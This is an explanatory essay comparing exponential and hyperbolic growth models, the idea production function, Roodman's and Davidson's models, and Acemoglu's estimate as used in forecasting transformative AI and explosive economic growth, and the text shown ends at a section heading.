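# Accelerating growth models and trend extrapolation in forecasts of transformative AI

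## Growth curves and how a forecast is drawn from them

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and how quickly. This has not happened yet, so forecasters rely on trend extrapolation: they fit a curve to past data and extend it, assuming that whatever produced the trend will persist. The data may be world economic output, AI systems' test results, or research effort. Whichever data they use, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A curve with a constant growth rate and one with a rising growth rate can fit the same recent decade about equally well, yet give estimates of the size of the economy fifty years later that differ by a factor of five.

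Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. That seems about half right, because the choice of a curve rests on assumptions that no engineer can settle, but the curves also lead to different predictions, and evidence can bear on some of them.

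### Four curves and their doubling times

The quickest way to tell growth curves apart is to check for changes in the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large.

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Someone who saves $1,000 a year needs one year to get from $1,000 to $2,000 and two more to reach $4,000. A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. At 3% a year, a quantity of any size doubles in about 23 years.

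Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Two kinds matter here. In doubly exponential growth, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the curve never becomes vertical. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says he thinks recent models of AI progress have neglected this possibility. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date.

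Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, while super-exponential growth bends upward. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* shows this upward bend in world population from year 0 to 1970.

### The hyperbola and the date at which it ends

Hyperbolic growth comes from a small change to the equation for exponential growth. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made the change in 1960, in a study of world population, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it as

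dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate, as a fraction of current size, is s·y^B, where y is the size of the thing that grows, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale exponent. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy of twice the size grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.55, doubling the size raises the growth rate by about 46%.

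The solution, starting from a size y₀ today, is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. When it hits zero, y is infinite, and this happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Today's growth rate is s·y₀^B, so the expression simplifies to something a forecaster can work out on the back of an envelope:

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Suppose the world economy grows at 3% a year today and B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate from world output since 10,000 BCE. The time left before the hyperbola reaches infinity is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The table compares this hyperbola with a steady 3% trend, compounded continuously. Both are shown in multiples of today's output.

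| Years from now | Steady 3% growth | Hyperbola, B = 0.55 | Hyperbola's growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.9% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 8.8% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 24 | 17% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4,300 | 300% |

The steady trend doubles every 23 years. The hyperbola first doubles in 19 years, then in 13, 9 and 6. Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 61 years in total.

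After ten years the two curves are about 3% apart, a gap that one bad recession could open or close. After thirty years the hyperbola is 40% ahead, which is a large difference but hardly a transformed economy. Almost all of the divergence comes late, so a decade or two of data is little help in choosing between the curves. That takes a much longer record or a theory of what drives growth. The hyperbola's end date is also sensitive to its inputs, and is 91 years away if current growth is 2% instead of 3%.

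### What a singularity does and does not predict

Mathematicians call the date at which the curve turns vertical a singularity. Futurists have given the word further meanings. Fisher and Severini trace the futurist usage to a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that technological progress was approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. They count at least nine overlapping theories that now share the name. The mathematical sense is enough for what follows.

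No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so a model with a singularity must fail before the singularity's date. Von Foerster and his colleagues, for example, fitted world population with the curve N = C/(t₀ − t), which is the hyperbola with B = 1, and put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that they were not serious about infinite population. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The 2012 paper also describes a hyperbolic curve that matches estimates of world output from year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly but turns vertical in the middle of 2005.

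This is not enough reason to reject the hyperbola, because exponential curves also fail eventually. A population of rabbits grows exponentially until food runs short, and then its curve flattens into an S. Ord makes this comparison and concludes, rightly it seems, that a model can be useful over a limited range, and that some force missing from the equation has to take over before the singularity. He adds that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting earlier than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. In the table above, a hyperbola that broke down in year 50 would still have produced more than five times the output of the steady trend. So the infinity itself carries no information about the future, and the equation can't be used to predict how far up the curve the real process will get before something stops it.

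### Acceleration and discontinuity

Acceleration is a gradual rise in the growth rate, while a discontinuity is a sudden leap of many years' progress above an earlier trend. If output has been growing by 3% a year and then rises by 35% overnight, that leap equals about ten years of growth at the old rate. People often describe fast change as a "jump" when they mean a steep part of a smooth curve, which is not a discontinuity.

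Whether a given year counts as a leap depends on the baseline trend. In its fiftieth year, the hyperbola in the table grows as much as steady 3% growth would in five to six years. This would surprise someone who had extrapolated 3% growth, but not someone who had fitted the hyperbola. Roodman shows the same effect with historical data. On a chart that stretches out recent time and compresses the distant past, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line.

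The distinction matters in practice because smooth acceleration shows up in the data early, as growth rates rise slowly before they rise quickly. A true discontinuity may give no such warning, and a forecaster who fits curves to the data will then miss it.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His longer version lists three ways AI could qualify. It could be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment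 or over half of world wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons. Because the definition concerns AI's effects, a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities.

This definition is hard to use in forecasts. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Economic forecasters have therefore looked for a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth of gross world product (GWP, the world economy's inflation-adjusted annual output) above 30% a year, about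 ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in a year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes a world that loses half its output in a disaster and then grows by 40% as it rebuilds.

Forecasters often use explosive growth and transformative AI as proxies for each other, but they are different. An AI-driven surveillance state, for example, could transform society with GWP growing at 3%. Growth also crosses the threshold late. On the hyperbola in the table, it first passes 30% after about 54 years, when output is more than fifty times today's and less than seven years from becoming infinite.

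### The idea production function

The equation for hyperbolic growth describes a pattern and is silent about causes. Economists who want a cause usually turn to research, and to a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. The yearly addition to technology depends on both research effort and the existing level of technology.

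The exponent λ reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, because they repeat one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that a fixed research staff can produce, so technology grows only linearly.

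Jones's formula can still yield steady exponential growth if research effort keeps growing. Technology's growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats λ/β, called the returns to research effort or r, as the central quantity in any growth model built on the formula. If r is 0.5, effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%.

Now suppose that technology feeds back into research effort. If AI systems do all the research, and better software lets a fixed stock of chips run proportionally more of them, then L rises in proportion to A. The formula then gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to λ − β, so growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, that is, whenever r is above one. Much of the argument about AI and growth is about whether this feedback will exist and how large the two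 exponents are.

### Three series and four positions

The dispute concerns three data series. World output has the longest record and a more or less agreed unit, though the early figures are educated guesses. Research effort, the input to Jones's formula, covers the people and, increasingly, the AI systems that do research. AI capability is the most directly relevant to the question but the hardest to measure, because it has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo points, the standard rating, or as exponential in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

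A popular measure for these forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon measured by the research organisation METR at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. From a horizon of 16 hours, two years of growth at the slower rate would lead to tasks of about a month of full-time work, while the faster rate would lead to tasks of about two years. Both forecasts are ordinary exponentials, and they differ only in which period of past data the forecaster extrapolates. If the doubling time itself is falling, neither forecast fits, because both assume that it stays constant.

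People explain these series in four ways, and someone can hold one view about the economy and another about AI. The first view is that growth is steady and recent rates will hold or decline, which for world output means growth of about 2.5% a year or less in Roodman's statement of the conventional view. The second is that growth depends on scale, because a larger economy innovates faster. Davidson argues on this basis that growth could speed up again once AI systems can multiply with output as human populations used to. The third view, which follows the economist Robin Hanson, is that growth jumps, with history divided into exponential eras that are each far faster than the one before. The fourth is that automated AI research could accelerate itself. As Tadepalli (2026) puts it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI systems could improve AI software quickly enough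 to keep progress accelerating even if neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grows.

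## The case for extrapolating steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, in the figures that Roodman uses. At that rate, income doubles about every 41 years and grows roughly 29-fold over two centuries. The United States is the natural country to examine because it has long been near the economic frontier, where growth has to come from new technology. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting technology that richer ones already have, but their growth slows as they catch up, as Japan's did.

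Electric power reached nearly every factory and home without causing a lasting rise in growth, though someone who foresaw its spread in 1900 could reasonably have predicted one. Since 1947, US output has grown by about 3% a year and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Computers and the internet came closest to changing the trend. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Eight years with an extra percentage point of growth leave output per hour about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is hard to see on a chart where income rises 29-fold.

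Someone who expects steady growth can still think these technologies were important. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas Fisher and Severini trace, holds that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, and that a succession of S-curves adds up to one exponential trend. Kurzweil draws far more dramatic conclusions from this than most economists would, but the idea is also consistent with a modest forecast. If growth of 1.7% has always depended on new technologies arriving as the gains from older ones ran out, AI may be the next of these technologies, and a forecaster could consider it very impressive and still predict 1.7% growth.

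Some past forecasts of acceleration have also failed badly. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of accelerating technology. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. One bad forecast proves little, and people have wrongly predicted stagnation too, but Adams extrapolated from real data, as later forecasters of acceleration do.

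### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

A long trend is more convincing when there is a reason for it. The best-known reason comes from Jones's idea production function. Dividing both sides by A, the level of technology, gives technology's growth rate in terms of research effort, L:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, the denominator, A^β, rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of research effort.

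Economists call this account "semi-endogenous". Growth comes from research done inside the economy, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, which is set outside the model.

The number of researchers can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of people do research. That share can't exceed 100%, so eventually only population growth can add researchers, and population growth is slowing. Roodman puts it at 2.9% a year in the United States in the 1820s and 0.7% in the 2010s. World population growth slows from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection.

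If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would halve after 1/(β × current growth rate) years and keep falling toward zero. The same expression, with B in place of β, gives the time left before a hyperbola reaches infinity, since B speeds growth up while β slows it down.

Jones's account attributes past growth to a research effort that kept expanding, and it implies that growth will slow once the expansion ends. On this view, extending the American trend to 2100 is somewhat optimistic, unless AI or something else takes over from population as a source of growth.

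### How much harder ideas have become to find

If Jones is right, research effort should have risen a great deal while growth stayed flat. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this across the US economy and within particular industries. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and data in detail.

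Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of college-educated men, so that less talented researchers, who earn less, count for less. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

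In the working paper, the effective number of researchers in the United States rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growing at the same rate.

A well-known reply to numbers like these is that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product might be constant, and so might their productivity. This is why Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products. Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density grew by a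 steady 35% a year, while the number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold. The increase is 8-fold under a narrow definition of whose spending counts as chip research and 26-fold under a broad one.

The table gives some of the working paper's estimates. The last column shows r, the returns to research effort, which equals 1/β here because Bloom and colleagues set λ to one.

| What was growing | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β | r |
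|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 | 3.8–6.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Sales of listed US firms, three decades | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The pattern has exceptions. On one of two measures, research productivity for cotton yields rose slightly. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas can become easier to find for a while. But fewer than 5% of the listed firms had roughly constant research productivity. If some research effort is duplicated (λ = 0.75), the halving time for economy-wide research productivity lengthens only from 13 years to 17. A 2020 follow-up, cited by the science and technology blog Nintil, found the same pattern outside the United States.

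The meaning of this pattern is less clear. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect exponential growth from a constant number of people. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more than the first, and it is unsurprising that it took more researchers. Bloom and colleagues more or less concede this when they remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The concession leaves their result intact but makes the steadiness of the American trend look stranger, because if exponential growth isn't the default, something must have sustained it.

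The cause is also disputed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* questions whether a shortage of good ideas explains the productivity slowdown of the past fifty years. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention other possible causes, such as firms doing "defensive" research to protect their market position, or cuts to publicly funded basic science. If those matter a lot, the true β is lower than the one in the table, and the outlook for research is better.

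The gap between the first two rows of the table matters most for forecasts of AI. Fully automated research would accelerate if r were above one. The estimate of r is 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for computer chips. The low figure for the economy is good evidence for steady growth, but it is not evidence that progress in computing would stay steady.

The economy-wide figure also shows how much the trend has depended on adding researchers. If research effort grew only as fast as the US population did in the 2010s, at 0.7% a year, technology would eventually grow at only about 0.2% a year. If effort stopped growing entirely, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would halve in about 20 years and halve again in another 40.

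### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The growth record is about technology in general, and AI could still be an exception. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, tried to estimate AI's effect directly. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024, starts from the individual tasks that make up people's jobs. It uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem, under which

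productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimates the share of tasks in two steps, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a later essay of his. Simple office and cognitive tasks that AI could automate by the end of the 2020s make up about 20% of work in the US economy. Based on how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work.

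As for the result, Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) gives a productivity gain of less than 0.66% over ten years. Dividing 0.66% by 5% implies an average cost saving of about 13% on each affected task. The whole calculation is then roughly

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.0065

Acemoglu lowers the gain to 0.53% if many of the remaining tasks are complex and harder for AI to learn. He estimates a larger gain in GDP, of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the productivity effect at about 0.06 percentage points a year. Nobody could detect that in an economy whose productivity grows by 2% a year, so if Acemoglu is right, AI will change the trend no more than electricity did.

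The arithmetic is simple, so readers can try their own inputs. If firms automated the full 20% within the decade, the gain would be 2.6%. If AI reached half of all work and halved the cost of that work, the gain would be 25%, or a little over 2% a year, which would double the usual growth of American productivity. This last figure is rough because Hulten's theorem is most reliable for small changes. Acemoglu's estimate is small because he chose small inputs, which are judgements about how AI and its adoption will develop.

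Verschuere and Cameron (2026), in *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, make a related criticism of economists' forecasts in general. They say the models concentrate on what AI can do now, but that how fast AI spreads and how much of a given job it can eventually do matter more. Their model predicts long-run output gains of roughly $2 trillion and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. The gain is about 7% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, which is several times Acemoglu's figure but far below explosive growth.

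A more basic limitation is that Acemoglu's formula has no term for research. It treats AI as a way of doing existing tasks more cheaply, which raises the level of output once. People expect explosive growth because they think AI would speed up the discovery of new technology, including better AI. The formula omits this effect, so its small estimate isn't evidence against explosive growth, though it is a good argument against the claim that cheaper office work alone will transform the economy.

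Acemoglu has largely kept to his figures. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reported his estimate of the productivity gain as roughly 0.55% over the next decade. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that in his later essay he stands by 5% of tasks and 1.5% of GDP, though he calls the first figure "no more than a guesstimate". He concedes in the essay that AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but adds that few applications have appeared that are both easy to adopt and change how firms produce things. He thinks his forecast is holding up so far.

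That position is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend mostly on the second input, the speed of adoption. If the forecast still holds even though capability has exceeded expectations, that is because adoption is slow.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat improving AI methods, building useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because, although methods can improve in months, adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change.

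Electricity is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Acemoglu says that central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He thinks AI could spread even more slowly, because firms have to divide tasks between people and models, retrain staff and work out what the technology is good for. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in April 2026 that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, contrary to the predictions of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

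Acemoglu's examples suggest why the last part of a job is so hard to automate. AI may take over some of an X-ray technician's work with images, but the technician also takes patients' histories, organises documents and coordinates with other staff, so automating one task doesn't remove the job. Acemoglu has used speech-recognition software since 1997. One version was advertised as 99% accurate, but a single error can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. This checking takes up much of the time he saved by automating most of the work. Economists have formal models in which such slow tasks hold back total output.

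There are strong reasons to expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals, law firms and factories, and slow adoption lowers the growth rate. If AI eventually raises output by 40%, the gain adds less than 1% a year when spread over forty years, but more than 3% a year when spread over ten.

The gains may not always arrive slowly. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that measured productivity follows a "J-curve", dipping while firms reorganise around a new technology and rising once they have finished. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he thinks the rise has begun, and notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The companies that build AI can also put new models to use sooner than anyone else. A hospital may take fifteen years to reorganise around a tool that an AI laboratory starts using the week it is ready. So slow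 diffusion is a much better argument against a sudden jump in world output than against a rapid acceleration of AI research.

### A trend with a cause that can change

The main objection to extending the American trend is that growth was steady while research effort rose 23-fold. A forecaster who extends the growth rate is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing at about the old pace. It could grow more slowly as populations stop expanding, or much faster if AI systems start to do research, and forecasters can't tell which from two hundred years of steady growth.

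Roodman argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Ideas aren't used up when they spread, so increasing people, capital and technology together should raise output more than proportionally. The larger economy can then support more people, capital and research, which speeds up growth. This can happen even while each researcher becomes less productive, so he regards the conflict with Bloom and colleagues as partly an illusion.

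Steady growth requires the scale exponent B to be exactly zero. Standard growth models avoid this requirement by assuming that something, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman lets every input respond to the economy, steady positive growth almost never occurs. Jones suggests that population growth is the ultimate source of the steadiness. Roodman considers this sensible, but points out that American population growth fell fourfold while income growth barely changed. He concludes that the last two centuries may be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

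Defenders of steady growth can answer part of this. Research effort grew much faster than population because a rising share of resources went into research, which explains how growth continued as population growth fell. It doesn't explain why the two changes offset each other so closely. Defenders can also point out that a trend may be reliable before anyone understands it, and that this one has continued despite several theories of why it should change.

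Their best reply is probably that the United States has already multiplied its research effort by 23 without growth speeding up, so people who expect AI researchers to change the trend have to explain what would be different this time. The obvious difference is how fast research effort could increase. With r at 0.3, technology could grow by 30% a year only if research effort multiplied by about 2.4 every year, compared with 1.04 in the American record. A human workforce can't expand that fast, but an AI workforce might for a time. The case for steady growth then depends on how long that expansion could continue and how much of the resulting research would reach the rest of the economy.

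## The case that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger

Before the past century, economies probably enlarged their own research workforce as they grew, though this has been unusual since. Better harvests kept more children alive, and a larger population contained more people who might improve the harvest again. On this view, growth sped up for thousands of years because the economy was getting larger. It stopped speeding up when people began to have smaller families, and it could speed up again if AI systems did the research that extra people used to do.

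### A forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot began their 1960 study with a point about exponential growth, which Roodman retells. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1% a year, whether or not they have contact. Exponential growth therefore needs no interaction between people. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. How much people interact depends on how many of them there are, so von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate depend on population size, and this gave them the hyperbola.

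They fitted it to estimates of world population over about 2,000 years. Roodman suspects that they chose the end date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it. They could have done this with a slide rule, because once the date is fixed, the remaining relationship is a straight line in logarithms.

When B is 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years left, the curve implied growth of 1.5% a year. In 1968, when actual growth peaked at 2.1%, it implied 1.7%. By 2019 it implied about 13%, while world population was growing by about 1%. In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the curve gives a population of roughly two trillion, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

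This forecast failed completely. The curve had fitted two millennia of estimates, but the growth rate departed from it within a decade of the study's publication because parents had fewer children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why growth might follow this pattern. He drew on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee and on Simon Kuznets's argument that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everyone. In its simplest form, his explanation has three steps.

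First, more people produce more ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of discovering something useful, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to population, P:

growth rate of A = g·P

Next, ideas raise output. Output, Y, depends on technology and on the number of people working a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^(1−f)

Here f is land's share of output. Because the land is fixed, each extra farmer adds less than the one before.

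Finally, higher output supports a larger population. When income per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Because output per person then stays constant, P^f rises in proportion to A. If f is a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

Together the steps give

growth rate of P = (g/f)·P

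This is the hyperbola with B equal to 1, the same curve that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted.

The model also explains why people improved their technology for thousands of years without getting much richer. Almost all of the gains went into feeding more people. Roodman assumes an average income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, measured in 1990 dollars, and takes estimates of $467 for year 1 and $566 for 1500 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Kremer fitted a model of this kind to population estimates from one million BCE to 1960 and got a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

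The first step is too generous if ideas get harder to find. Jones's idea production function can take its place, with research effort, L, proportional to population. The scale exponent then becomes

B = λ − β·f

Growth accelerates as long as f is smaller than r, the returns to research effort, which equals λ/β. Roodman derives an equivalent condition for an economy that also uses capital and skills, where f is the combined share of all inputs that a larger output can't increase. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern United States imply an r of about 0.3, and Roodman, for illustration, gives natural resources a share of 0.1. With those numbers, growth would accelerate despite the fall in research productivity.

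Large countries don't grow faster than small ones, though this account seems to imply that they should. Because ideas cross borders, a fair test would have to compare societies that couldn't learn from one another. Davidson quotes Charles Jones's remark that Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians.

Kremer compared five regions that were out of contact with one another from about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. At that time all of their inhabitants were hunter-gatherers, but their populations differed greatly in size. By 1500 the regions also differed greatly in technology, and their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population.

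If the order were random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. That is decent evidence for a theory about prehistory, though it comes from only five cases, and population wasn't the only difference between them. Davidson notes that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone could explain why it developed farming first.

### Twelve thousand years of output, with shocks

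Most earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve to history and treated the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. This is a problem when growth depends on the size of the economy, because shocks then have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population reduces output immediately, and the smaller economy then grows more slowly for a long time. Roodman wanted a model that included these after-effects, and he found the mathematics in finance, where economists use it to price stock options. He also hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible instead of certain.

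In Roodman's model, output changes at every instant by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) − w·Y)·dt + v·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The term with s produces hyperbolic growth. The constant w is the rate at which society loses productive things, including knowledge. The last term is the random shock, in which dW is a tiny step of a random walk and v sets how large the steps are. Because the shocks are random, histories that start from the same point and follow this equation can differ. People might invent the wheel a thousand years early in some and never invent it in others.

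Roodman fitted the equation to 36 estimates of gross world product. They begin in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest. For the years after 1950, he used one figure per decade, because short-term ups and downs in yearly figures could bias the estimate of long-run growth.

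His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so B = 0, which would mean exponential growth, is about eleven standard errors away. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The table shows how the results change with the data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
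| The same, with the oldest figures cut by 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures barely change the projected date, although they do matter to the separate dispute over whether growth accelerated smoothly. Using population instead of output moves the date more than a century later, because the population series includes the recent fall in birth rates.

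Even with randomness included, the fitted equation makes it almost certain that output will eventually become infinite. Starting from output in 2019, the probability that this never happens is about 10^−69. Nobody can be that sure about the world economy. The figure assumes that the equation is correct and leaves out the much larger chance that it's wrong.

Some of this certainty comes from the form of the shock term. If output rises 100-fold, the accelerating part of the growth rate rises about 13-fold, but the typical shock rises only about 3.5-fold. As a result, bad shocks almost never stop the acceleration in a large enough economy. Roodman chose this form because it lets him calculate the probabilities exactly, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random history has been. The certainty also depends on where the model starts. When he fits it to data from one million BCE onward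 and starts it there, the probability that humanity never takes off is 98%.

### Why the model gives 2047

The date of 2047 looks too early for an economy growing at 3%. On a smooth hyperbola with the same B, such an economy would reach infinity in 2080, 61 years after 2019. Reaching it in 2047 would require a growth rate of about 6.5% in 2019. Roodman's model gives the earlier date because its growth rate depends only on the economy's size and on shocks that don't persist. In the model, the slow growth of recent decades is therefore bad luck that is about to end. Davidson calculates that the model's median prediction for growth in 2019 was 7.1%, about twice the actual rate.

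Roodman found the same weakness when he tested how well data up to each date would have predicted the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the earlier surprises. Figures since 1990 have been consistently low in the simulated range. If the model were right, surprises in one direction wouldn't come in runs like this. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

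Davidson built a cruder model to correct for this. It divides history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6 and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. It then starts from the actual recent growth rate and repeatedly multiplies it by a past change, drawn at random each time with a preference for recent ones. The growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time output doubled, so this model still tends towards explosive growth.

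Davidson's preferred settings give a 10% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2036, an even chance by 2093 and a 15% chance that it never happens. In Roodman's model, the median first year of such growth is 2043. The 50-year gap between the medians depends on whether a forecaster treats the slow growth since 1960 as noise or as the new starting point. Davidson thinks his version gives the slowdown too much weight, since some return to the older trend is likely. It still seems the better guide, because Roodman's model wrongly implies that the economy is growing at 7% a year today.

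### Roodman's own reading

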